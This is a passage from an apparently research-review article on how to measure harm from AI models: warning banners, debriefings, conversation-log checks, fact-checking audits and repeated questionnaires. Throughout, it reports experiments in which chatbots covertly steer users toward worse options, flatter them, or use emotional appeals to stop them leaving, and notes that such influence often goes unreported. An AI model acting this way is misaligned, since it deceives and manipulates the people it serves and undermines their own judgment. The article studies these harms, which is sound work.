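Several reasons could explain why these warnings worked and the banners hardly did. One is a difference in what the assistant was trying to change. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, which their labels did not change. Someone who learns that an agent has a hidden aim has a reason to doubt its claims about investing. But someone told that they did nothing wrong in a quarrel may enjoy hearing it even from an assistant they know is flattering them.

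The warnings also differed in detail and timing. A banner says that the chatbot *may* flatter, and users have to work out for themselves when it does. DISARM pointed to the flattering sentence. In the bookshop experiment, Salvi and colleagues warned one group in advance and labeled the promoted books "Sponsored", but 55.5% still chose one, which wasn't significantly below the 61.2% without labels. So telling people which books the chatbot favored wasn't enough. The labels didn't show how its descriptions made the other books sound worse.

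*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) compared warnings given before a conversation with warnings given during it. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with the same chatbot, which was scripted to make ten manipulative moves. Without any warning, participants followed its suggestions after these moves 71.7% of the time. This fell to 53.7% when an animated dog barked at suspect replies and showed a short message that people could dismiss. A briefing beforehand didn't significantly reduce this rate, and neither did a version of the dog that required a written response. With only about 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from either.

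The 78% also needs some caution, because DISARM took its tags from the agent's own plan, which wouldn't be available from a real manipulative product. When Smith and colleagues asked a language model to find the tactics from the text alone, it hardly agreed with human annotators. The beliefs were also self-reported, and someone who has just learned that a chatbot was pushing a claim may rate that claim lower to look independent. A choice with real money at stake would be harder to explain that way. Testing DISARM and a plain banner on the same flattering assistant would also help.

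### What people report after a debriefing

At the end of such experiments, researchers tell participants what was really going on. Asking the same questions before and after this debriefing shows how much knowing this changes their answers.

In Smith and colleagues' study, people who had seen no warnings rated the advice as more biased after they learned the agent's hidden aim (5.3 out of 7, up from 4.3), but their intention to act on it fell only from 4.2 to 3.6. In the bookshop experiment, for each of the persuasive chatbots, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about five percentage points after the debriefing, and most of those who had wanted the book still wanted it.

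The influence may have lasted even after people learned about it. Or people may have found good reasons of their own to like the advice or the book, in which case there may be little harm to report. The bookshop results fit either interpretation. It is more worrying that people still intend to follow advice that serves a harmful aim.

A debriefing also puts pressure on people to agree. Participants who hear from a scientist that the agent manipulated them may say so on the questionnaire even if they don't believe it. Researchers could reduce this problem by first describing all the versions of the assistant and asking people to guess which one they had. Drug trials sometimes ask patients to guess their treatment too. With two equally common versions, guessing at random would be right half the time, so accuracy above 50% would show that people had noticed something.

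### What a fall in reports can mean

These experiments changed an assistant or added a warning, then measured influence separately from what people reported. The two were not consistently related.

| What changed | Measured influence | What people reported |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chatbot hid its intent (Salvi and colleagues) | Choices of sponsored books fell from 61.2% to 40.7% | Reports of bias fell from 22.3% to 14.6% |
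| "Sponsored" labels and a warning (Salvi and colleagues) | No significant change | Accuracy in identifying promoted books rose from 17.9% to 35.1% |
| Banner about sycophancy (Ibrahim and colleagues) | No reliable change | Trust and perceived objectivity fell slightly |
| Short warning at suspect replies (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | Compliance fell from 71.7% to 53.7% | No significant change in flagging or awareness |
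| Turn-by-turn explanations (Smith and colleagues) | Belief shift fell from 15.3 to 3.3 points | Perceived bias rose from 4.3 to 5.6 out of 7 |

The evidence is mixed on whether the most effective influence is the least reported. Some of the AI Watchdog results suggest that it is. Participants could flag any reply they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged one that was. They flagged flattery only 4.0% of the time and followed the suggestion that came with it 77.0% of the time, the highest rate of any tactic. They flagged claims to human feelings or memories more often (14.0%) and complied slightly less (73.3%). However, the study had no version of the chatbot without the flattery, and many people would have accepted those suggestions anyway. And among the bookshop chatbots that didn't disclose the sponsorship, the most persuasive one also drew the most reports of bias.

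The results do support the weaker claim that a fall in reports is ambiguous. Suppose an assistant steers 40% of its users and 30% of those report it, so 12% of all users file a report. After an update, only 4% do. The assistant may now steer about 13% of users, who report it at the same rate as before, or it may still steer 40%, of whom only 10% report it. The company's complaint figures would be the same in either case, and it would have a strong incentive to announce the first explanation.

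### What users can still report

Self-report is still useful for pressure, regret and distress, which only the user knows. If someone says they felt guilty about ending a conversation, measuring their later choices could not prove them wrong.

Researchers can also study these experiences in randomized experiments. In one experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), participants imagined saying goodbye to an AI companion and read its reply. They were randomly assigned either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies taken from real apps, including an appeal to the fear of missing out and an attempt to restrain the user. They then rated how manipulative the reply seemed and whether they would stop using the app. Researchers could run a similar experiment with people's own conversations and ask how much pressure they felt to stay.

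The test of a scale of felt pressure is whether scores differ between the groups as expected. Sensitivity in the usual sense doesn't apply, because there is no better evidence of the feeling to check the answers against.

Regret takes longer to develop, so studying it requires trials that last weeks or months.

### The missing study

No published experiment has yet given a validated scale of manipulation or sycophancy to people randomly assigned to known versions of an assistant and asked them about their own conversations. Strangers' ratings on the Social Sycophancy Scale come closest, but they concern somebody else's chat. The existing experiments already contain most of the parts for such a study. It would need at least four versions of the assistant:

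- a neutral one that sets out the options
- an open persuader that says which option it favors and gives honest reasons
- a covert one that steers people toward a worse option
- a flattering one that agrees with whatever the user proposes

The open persuader is there to test specificity. People may call any assistant manipulative if it argues with them, and a comparison with only a neutral assistant wouldn't reveal this.

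Everyone would do the same task and make a choice with a small amount of real money at stake. They would complete the scale before any debriefing but after the choice, because questions about pressure could put them on their guard. Raters who don't know which version they are reading should also check the logs. In AI Watchdog, two raters checked 51 scripted manipulative replies and both found manipulation in only 40, so some participants probably encountered less manipulation than the researchers intended.

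Suppose 400 people use the covert assistant and 400 use the neutral one. If 120 of the first 400 score above the cutoff for "manipulated", sensitivity is 30%. If 360 of the other 400 score below it, specificity is 90%. A lower cutoff would catch more manipulated users but also wrongly include more of the others, so the researchers should choose the cutoff on half the sample and test it on the other half. They should also compare the scale with guessing. If answers had nothing to do with the version people used, sensitivity and specificity would add up to 100%. Here they add up to 120%, compared with about 112% for the direct question in the bookshop.

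These figures describe how well the scale detects *exposure* to a manipulative assistant. It is harder to measure how well the scale detects people whose decisions the assistant changed, because nobody can observe what each person would otherwise have chosen. But the experiment can set an upper limit on the share of those people the scale detects. Suppose 60 in every 100 users of the covert assistant choose the option it pushes, compared with 25 in every 100 users of the neutral one. If the push never drives anyone away from the option, it changed the decisions of 35 of those 60. If only 6 of the 60 score above the cutoff, the scale detected at most 17% of the people whose decisions changed (6 / 35), even if all six were among the 35. If the push does drive some people away, it changed more than 35 decisions in the option's favor, and the upper limit is below 17%.

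The results would apply only to the kinds of influence that researchers can ethically assign. Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical problems and sensibly excluded people with physical or mental illnesses, but this left out some of the users most at risk. A scale that detects 30% of people steered toward a worse purchase might detect a much higher share of people whose companion app uses emotional appeals to keep them from leaving, or a much lower share of people whose assistant encourages a delusion. Each type of harm needs its own estimate, and for the most severe types researchers will have to rely on records of what happened to real users.

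## Checks against records: conversation logs, ratings and facts

In a record check, researchers compare what a user reports with separate evidence about the same event, such as the conversation log, a usage log or a fact-check of the assistant's answers. In the quarrel over the guest list, the log would show whether the assistant gave the friend's side, even if the user had forgotten. But without random assignment, a log can't prove that the assistant caused what happened next.

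### Severe cases in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They looked for conversations that could weaken users' grip on their own beliefs, values or actions, and distinguished three forms of this potential "disempowerment":

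- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming that a government plot is targeting them.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user hands moral judgments over to the assistant, for example by asking it whether they are a good person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions that depend on their values, for example by having the assistant script every message to a partner.

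To protect privacy, language models rather than people read the conversations. A small model removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Of the three forms, reality distortion most often had a severe rating for potential, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two forms was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential for any form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software.

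In the conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, the assistant seldom invented false information. It far more often confirmed what the user already believed. A questionnaire with separate sections for sycophancy and misinformation would therefore need a rule for which section covers such cases.

Rates this low are hard to estimate. A rate of 0.076% means 76 in 100,000 conversations. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 50 of the 76 would be mistakes. In the researchers' validation test, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but that measure counts "severe" as agreeing with "moderate". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

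The figures also give the share of conversations affected rather than the share of people, which a questionnaire would measure. If every conversation carried the same independent risk of 0.076%, someone who had 200 conversations a year would have a 14% chance of at least one severe case. Cases probably cluster among certain users, so the actual share of people affected could be much smaller. Sharma and colleagues couldn't calculate that share because they examined each conversation on its own.

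### What a thumbs-up can show

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to over 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. They also looked for signs in the conversations that the potential harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had written.

| Form of distortion | Thumbs-up rate where there was moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate where the chat showed signs of actual distortion |
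|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgment | Above average | Well below average |
| Action | Above average | Well below average |

The ratings in the last column are low partly because the researchers used users' expressions of regret to help identify these cases. A user who has just written "I should have listened to my own intuition" is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. Someone who sent the message and regretted it a week later, without telling the assistant, would not be included. The low ratings therefore don't establish that users generally withdraw their approval once an assistant has led them to act against their values.

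A conversation can show signs that a user adopted a false belief without the user expressing regret. In the December sample, most users who adopted a false belief still held it at the end of the conversation. They had no reason to give a thumbs-down, which would explain why conversations with actual reality distortion received above-average ratings.

The ratings have other weaknesses. Each applies to a whole conversation, so a high rating may reflect a good recipe that came before the bad advice. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more candid answer. The ratings also come only from people who chose to give them. In interviews with 16 users for *Feedback by Design* (2026), inexperienced users commonly abandoned an unsatisfactory chat, and one said of giving feedback, "I didn't know it was possible."

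Selection also makes trends hard to interpret. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during 2025. Sharma and colleagues suggest that users may have sent fewer ratings about basic mistakes as models made fewer of them, which would leave troubling conversations as a larger share of the total.

Users also give feedback in their messages. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) sorts it into five kinds: repeating a request, correcting an error, objecting without a correction, asking "Are you sure?", and praise. Users can give this feedback without finding a feedback button, but they still have to notice that something is wrong.

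### Errors that users miss, and errors they imagine

Someone who believes a false answer can't report it as false, and a skeptic may report a true answer as false.

| | False answers reported as wrong (out of 20) | True answers reported as wrong (out of 80) | Total reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting user | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Skeptical user | 8 | 16 | 24 |

The skeptic reports eight times as many errors, and two-thirds of those reports are mistaken. If researchers knew the share of false answers a user spots (s) and the share of true answers the user wrongly rejects (f), they could work backward:

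true error rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

For the skeptic, this gives (0.24 − 0.20) / (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.20, the true rate. But if the researchers thought s was 0.30 instead of 0.40, they would estimate a rate of 0.40, twice the true one. To estimate s and f well enough, they would have to fact-check many of the answers, and then they would hardly need the user's count.

Real users seem to push back more against disagreement than against error. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. When the assistant challenged a position the user had stated, 19% of users who replied pushed back if the assistant was right and 24% if it was wrong. When it endorsed the user's position, 7% of those who replied pushed back if it was right and 12% if it was wrong, so about 88% did not push back against a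 mistaken endorsement.

Language models judged both the pushback and the correctness in that study, and their judgments of correctness often disagreed. When a second model judged a sample of the challenges, 14% of users pushed back against correct ones and 27% against incorrect ones, a much wider gap than in the main figures. Accuracy may therefore affect users' reactions more than it appears to in those figures, at least when the assistant disagrees with the user.

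Trained people miss errors too. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites a study in which medical trainees detected AI hallucinations (made-up or false content) with 55% accuracy, and with 44.2% accuracy in complex clinical cases. Random guessing would have given 50% if half the answers had been false.

Some users realize that they can't know whether they have been affected by hallucinations. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked people whether they had experienced them, and 68% said yes, 18% said no and 14% were unsure. One respondent wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." A questionnaire with only "yes" and "no" options would misclassify this person.

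People also have different standards for what makes an answer true. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) is based on 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people wanted claims with sources, others wanted expert opinions, and others wanted unpopular views. Two users could therefore read the same answer and disagree about whether it was misinformation.

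Asking people how often AI makes mistakes in general has the same problems. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. People who were very or extremely concerned about AI had 4.6 times the odds of saying it makes mistakes often, compared with people who weren't concerned. Using AI made no clear difference to people's answers. Seeing errors may have made people concerned, but people may also have answered according to their general opinion of AI.

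About three-quarters of those asked said they check AI output at least some of the time. The Press Gazette article *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to sources. Both figures could be true, since people can check an answer without opening its links. But both are self-reports of a habit that people may like to think they have. The second could be tested against click logs.

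### What audits measure

Auditors avoid these problems by questioning assistants directly and having experts check the answers. In a European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) audit of answers to news questions, 45% had at least one significant issue. Poor sourcing was more common (31%) than major inaccuracy (20%), so the 45% includes answers with no major inaccuracy. ASIS, an association of security professionals, notes that the rate of significant issues for BBC-related questions fell from 51% in an earlier study to 37%.

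Two audits published in August 2026 appear to conflict. The broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The questions contained false stories from China, Iran and Russia. One was "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", when Russia had carried out the attack. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories. But when the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked about false claims and fake content circulating online, several models repeated misinformation, even after the charity had published corrections.

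The two audits asked different questions, which could explain their different results. Neither audit measures how much misinformation ordinary users receive, because ordinary users ask about other things, such as recipes, rashes and tax forms. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) comes closer. It checked 800 real questions and answers from 25 models that are now outdated, and found hallucinations in 251 of them (31.4%). Of these, 157 contradicted known facts, and the other 94 contradicted the user's own message or something earlier in the chat. Users could in principle have spotted those 94 by rereading the conversation, but would have needed outside knowledge for the rest.

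### Testing exposure and belief

A fact-checked transcript measures exposure, meaning which false statements a user received, while a knowledge test measures what the user believes now.

Researchers can combine conversation logs with factual tests by writing the test questions from the transcript. If an assistant told someone that they could safely drink alcohol with a certain medicine, the test would include that claim, mixed in with true claims from the same chat. People who asked about the medicine but received a correct answer could take the same test. If 40% of the misinformed users get the question wrong, compared with 25% of the others, the 15-percentage-point gap is a rough estimate of the false answer's effect. The estimate is rough because users who already believed the claim may have worded their questions in a way that invited the false answer. Afterward, the researchers should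 tell everyone the correct answers.

Fact-checkers sometimes need information from the user to judge an answer. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Many answers were accurate, but some presented old information as current, and others gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. If a user in Scotland asked about a benefit and got the English rules, a checker who didn't know where the user lived could mark the answer as correct. Dating every message and asking users for their location would solve both problems.

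Self-report is more useful for learning what happened after the chat. Only the user can report that they discovered the error three weeks later, when an office rejected their application, or that they paid a late fee, argued with a relative or stopped trusting the assistant even for things it does well. A good misinformation questionnaire would ask about these events, while fact-checkers would count the false statements.

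### Reported use and logged use

Researchers can check reports of use more easily than reports of harm, because a log records each message automatically. Still, most studies of students' chatbot use rely on what students say, according to *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026). That paper instead analyzes the logs of a learning assistant at a university with 77,543 students.

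*Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025) compared survey answers with chatbot logs for teachers in Sierra Leone. Of 166 teachers surveyed, 77.4% said they consulted the chatbot for information about teaching, a higher rate of use than in the logs, where the median teacher used it only once a month. Shared phones may explain some of the difference. 40% of teachers said they had lent their phones to colleagues who wanted to use the chatbot, and a teacher who borrowed a phone could truthfully report use that the log attributed to someone else.

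Users' reports about the *kind* of use can differ even more from the logs. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51.0% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". Among the 237 people who donated their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship.

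These answers don't contradict one another, because someone can use a chatbot mainly for fun and still confide in it once. The classification also counted some role-play as companionship. However, in the same paper, only 47.8% of people who did not name companionship as their main use had a companionship conversation, which is hard to reconcile with the 92.9%. Both figures could describe the same donors only if at least 86% of them had named companionship as their main use, so the two percentages probably refer to different groups.

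A harm questionnaire that asks only about a person's main use could miss most of the conversations in which emotional pressure might occur. It is better to ask whether the person did a specific thing in the past week, such as telling the chatbot about a personal problem, and to use the log to count how often.

### What transcripts leave out

In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, the psychiatrist Morrin (2026) argues that even if logs are more accurate than memory, transcripts should not replace questionnaires in mental health research, because two people can write similar words in very different states of mind. One may be agitated and fixed in a belief, and the other calm and open to doubt. Some of the patients at highest risk say the least, while others with bizarre and disorganized thoughts pose no danger to anyone.

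The same is true of less serious conversations. A user who writes "You know better than me" may mean it, be joking, or be ending an argument they have lost interest in. When Sharma and colleagues searched for users who treated the assistant as an authority, their model also flagged conversations in which users had ordered the assistant to call them "Master".

A transcript also ends when the user closes the chat, so it can't show whether the user then sent the angry message, lost sleep or took the medicine. It may not include everything the user discussed with AI, because people can ask a second assistant about the first one's answer. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of the December conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. They think both figures are probably too low, because many users who regret following advice never come back to say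 so.

A conversation log is better evidence of what the assistant wrote than a questionnaire is, but the user is the better source on what they felt and what they did afterward.

### Collecting transcripts with consent

Researchers can compare transcripts with survey answers only if they have both from the same people, and several projects have collected both. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, could link survey answers to accounts internally for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Outside researchers have to ask users to donate their transcripts. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), participants requested their chat histories from OpenAI under European data protection law, donated them and then filled in a survey.

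In *Safety Nudges* (2026), participants installed a browser extension that collected their conversations during a two-week study with weekly surveys and a later follow-up. The extension required Chrome on a computer, so it would miss conversations on a phone. This method captures new conversations close to when people answer questions about them, but people may behave differently if they know researchers will read their chats. Donated histories contain conversations from before the study, although donors can delete embarrassing ones first.

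A study of a harm questionnaire could work like this:

1. Recruit people by how they use an assistant, without mentioning harm, and ask permission for the chats and the survey separately.
2. Give them the questionnaire before they reread any conversations, since rereading could change their answers.
3. Remove names and contact details on the participant's own device, before the chats reach the researchers.
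4. Have reviewers who haven't seen the answers rate the assistant's conduct and fact-check its claims.
5. Compare each answer with the conversations from the same recall period.
6. Interview some of the people whose answers and transcripts disagree.

In the last step, researchers would learn whether a user who reported no flattery had overlooked it, forgotten it or simply not minded.

Removing names doesn't make a chat history anonymous, because a job, a rare illness and a small town can together identify someone. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examines this risk using chat histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in the same four countries, publishes labels for each conversation but not the text. Chats also contain details about friends and relatives who never agreed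 to take part.

Donors can have some control over their data. In an experiment in Switzerland, *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), some participants could choose how much to share, for what purpose, and where and how long researchers would store it. Such choices may reassure people who would otherwise refuse. Refusals matter because donors may differ from everyone else. For example, people who feel ashamed of what they told an assistant are probably among the least likely to donate. Researchers should also give the questionnaire to those who refuse and check whether their answers differ from the donors'.

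Morrin also proposes linking donated chats, with consent, to health records such as hospital admissions and changes in medication. Right after a chat, researchers would ask people how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view and how strongly they want to continue. People could answer these questions without suspecting that the assistant had influenced them.

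## Repeated measurement: change, thresholds and late recognition of harm

The person in the guest-list quarrel could truthfully report no harm on the day of the chat, then report harm three months later, when the friend still isn't speaking to them. A questionnaire given once would record only one of these answers. Other effects of assistants build up slowly or wear off, so the result depends on when researchers ask.

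In a trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and friend-like and others cold and formal. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Meanwhile, sadness about conversations ending rose by about 2 points a week, slightly faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

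At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. The 44% who did had reported much more sadness than the others (65.6 versus 35.9), which is some evidence that the sadness ratings reflected real feeling. A survey after the first session would have shown that the product was appealing but missed most of this attachment.

### Telling change from error

Test–retest reliability, the stability of scores when nothing has changed, matters even more in studies of change, because both scores contain error. With a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.8, the typical error in one score is

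standard error of measurement = 10 × √(1 − 0.8) ≈ 4.5

One person's score must then change by about 12 points (1.96 × √2 × 4.5) before measurement error becomes an unlikely explanation. Group averages are much more precise because individual errors largely cancel out.

A measure also needs to be responsive, meaning that its score changes when the thing it measures changes. The question "Have you ever regretted following an assistant's advice?" would be very reliable but hardly responsive, because anyone who has answered yes once will keep answering yes, however many regrets they have had since.

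Even a real change may be too small to matter. Medical researchers usually find the smallest change that matters by comparing scores with answers to an anchor question. In *Establishing minimally clinically important differences for the orthostatic hypotension questionnaire (OHQ)*, for example, patients whose blood pressure drops when they stand up said whether their symptoms were much better, a little better, unchanged, a little worse or much worse.

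In a hypothetical example, 500 users fill in a 100-point scale measuring the pressure they feel from an assistant, then fill it in again four weeks later. The second time, they also answer "Compared with four weeks ago, how much pressure do you feel from the assistant?"

| Answer to the anchor question | Users | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Much more | 40 | +19 |
| A little more | 90 | +8 |
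| About the same | 260 | +1 |
| A little less | 80 | −5 |
| Much less | 30 | −16 |

The threshold for worsening is 8 points, based on people who felt a little more pressure, and the threshold for improvement is 5, based on those who felt a little less. The two thresholds often differ, so *Practical issues encountered while determining Minimal Clinically Important Difference in Patient-Reported Outcomes* recommends estimating them separately. Researchers could then report the share of each assistant's users who got worse by at least 8 points, which is easier to interpret than a difference in averages. Given the measurement error above, though, about 10% of people whose experience hadn't changed would also appear to worsen by that much by chance, so researchers need a comparison group to show how many of the recorded changes are real.

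The anchor has to correlate with the score, but the usual minimum of 0.30 is only a rule of thumb, and the blood pressure study required about 0.5. Many thresholds are poor. *The minimal important difference of patient-reported outcome measures*, a review of questionnaires on urinary incontinence in women, rated all 78 anchor-based thresholds it found low in credibility. For 42 of them, the anchor didn't identify a small but important difference.

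Some researchers use a fraction of the standard deviation instead, and the studies covered by *How is the minimal clinically important difference established* used values from 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. These thresholds are easy to calculate, but they aren't based on anyone's judgment of what matters.

Anchors have an extra weakness for AI harms, because users have to notice a change before they can report it. Someone whose reliance has grown a little every week may well answer "about the same". Asking about current severity on both occasions, as one of the blood pressure trials did, would help because people wouldn't have to remember how they were before. A relative can also rate the change.

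### Two trials, and how large their effects were

In the best-known trial of ordinary use, researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. Each week participants reported their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. According to usage records, they spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day using it.

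Loneliness fell very slightly over the four weeks, and so did contact with other people. But every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Participants who used it longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, but they chose how long to use it, and lonely people may choose to use it more.

Fang and colleagues measured all four outcomes with existing questionnaires, which is weaker support than it seems. They adapted the dependence questions from ones about other people to ones about a chatbot, so earlier evidence may not apply. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale gives stable scores, but that doesn't show it can detect change. The researchers also took their starting values for dependence and problematic use after the first week of chatting, so the measured change leaves out any effect of that week. By then, problematic use averaged 1.20 on a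 scale that starts at 1, so scores could hardly fall even if an assistant had helped people cut down.

The three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* had better comparison groups. Its 1,364 US participants discussed personal problems in 12 sessions with a flattering, neutral or challenging model, or used no model. Participants who used the flattering model rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. Time spent with others didn't differ detectably. Both outcomes were self-reported, and the satisfaction measure was exploratory.

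The difference is 0.20 standard deviations, which only just counts as important under the most lenient rule and falls far short under the strictest. Without an anchor, there is no good way to choose between the rules. The average could also hide very different experiences. If one user in ten lost two points of satisfaction and nobody else lost any, the average would fall by 0.2 points, which is close to the trial's result.

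Another outcome in this trial lost its baseline because the wording of the question changed. Before the trial, participants said how inclined they were to seek advice from "an AI chatbot", but the weekly surveys asked about the particular chatbot they had been using. The two questions didn't measure the same thing, so the researchers left the first answer out of their main analysis.

### When a person's standard changes

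Even identical wording doesn't guarantee comparable answers. Response shift, a change in how a person judges or understands a question, has three forms, which *The Role of Response-Shift in Studies Assessing Quality of Life Outcomes* describes for cancer patients. They could affect users of assistants as follows:

- **Recalibration:** the person's standard moves. Someone who now consults an assistant 30 times a day may regard ten times as light use.
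- **Reprioritization:** the person's values change. A user may stop caring about making decisions alone, and so no longer mind being unable to.
- **Reconceptualization:** the concept itself changes. "I have someone to talk to" may come to include the chatbot.

A person who has grown dependent can therefore give the same rating as before, or a better one. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because the treatments being compared may cause different response shifts, as *Implications of response shift for micro-, meso-, and macro-level healthcare decision-making* points out.

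People's standards for acceptable chatbot use may change quickly. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a model about relationships on five consecutive days. Afterwards they found it more acceptable for people to seek care and friendship from chatbots, and especially to tell them intimate things. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so being asked the same questions twice may have contributed to the change. Someone who has come to see intimate disclosure as normal is probably less likely to report having disclosed too much.

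In the same study, participants whose model remembered earlier chats did not report more disclosure than other participants, but the number of disclosures counted in their messages rose faster over the five days. They may have changed their idea of what counts as intimate, or they may not have kept track of how much they disclosed.

Sometimes a change in people's standards may itself be the harm. In the sycophancy trial, people became less satisfied with their social lives without spending less time with others. The researchers suggest that effortless understanding from an assistant leads people to expect more from friends and family. If so, a statistical correction for response shift would remove the effect the study was meant to detect.

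### The then-test

The usual way to detect recalibration is the then-test, in which people re-rate their earlier state by their present standard. In *Is there a response shift in generic health-related quality of life*, patients rated their health before brain tumor surgery and again six months later. Right after the second rating, they re-rated their health as it had been before surgery. A nurse told them not to try to reproduce their old answers.

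Suppose a user rates their reliance on an assistant as 3 out of 10 in January and 4 in July. In July, they also look back and rate their January reliance as 1.

- Observed change: 4 − 3 = 1
- Recalibration: 1 − 3 = −2
- Change by the July standard: 4 − 1 = 3

By this reckoning, reliance grew three times as much as the original ratings suggested.

The argument for the then-test is that people sometimes can't judge their situation until they have experienced a different one. A participant quoted in *Developing a patient-centered outcome measure for complementary and alternative medicine therapies II* said, "I never knew that I could feel like this." Similarly, a user who has only known a flattering assistant might need to try a more candid one before they can judge it.

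Retrospective ratings are vulnerable to faulty memory. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* concluded that faulty recall probably affects such ratings among older hospital patients. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) studied how people arrive at their answers and stated their objection in the title of their paper, *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*. People may also work backward from a belief about what must have happened. A user who has read that chatbots cause dependence could rate January as 1 because a low starting point fits that belief.

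For AI harms, a then-test can also pick up new knowledge. If a user learns in July that the assistant had been flattering them since January, their rating of January's flattery should go up. That increase reflects new information, not a change of standard. Researchers can better distinguish the two by using conversation logs or by having people rate the same sample conversation in January and July. Questions about countable behavior, such as "On how many days did you ask it what to do?", are also less affected by changes in people's standards.

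### Harm that people recognize later

The 185 support-group reports that Morrin and colleagues analyzed suggest that serious problems can last for months. The median length of chatbot use was 12 months and the median length of symptoms was four months, each among the reports that gave a figure. Only 33 of the 95 first-hand reports dated the start of the harm. Use may have been harmless for most of those 12 months, but a four-week trial could easily end before problems like these appear.

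Delay also distorts comparisons between versions of an assistant. Imagine that each month, 10% of harmed users who haven't yet recognized the harm come to do so. The share who have recognized it after t months is

1 − 0.9ᵗ

This share is 10% after one month, 47% after six and 72% after a year. If a company compared last year's assistant with one released last month, the new one would appear seven times safer even if it harmed just as many people. Researchers should compare versions at the same interval after use, and ask users when they received the advice and when they first thought it had harmed them.

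A break from AI assistants may help people see what using them had changed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or for one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (by 0.10 standard deviations), and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the break. Feelings of competence and autonomy differed only at that later follow-up, so a study that ended with the break would have missed those differences.

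In the two-week group, 41.5% said the break had improved their social lives and 42.3% said it had made little or no difference. Everyone knew they were on a break and could guess what the researchers expected, which may have biased these answers. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported using AI considerably less than the others, but usage data from the 326 people who shared it showed no significant difference.

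### Daily, weekly and delayed questions

These studies combined several schedules. Daily questions suit passing experiences such as mood or pressure, weekly ones suit dependence, and delayed ones suit regret and consequences. More frequent questions take up more of participants' time, while longer gaps make participants harder to find again.

| Study | Schedule | Share who stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Daily sessions and surveys for five days | About 90% of those who finished the first session |
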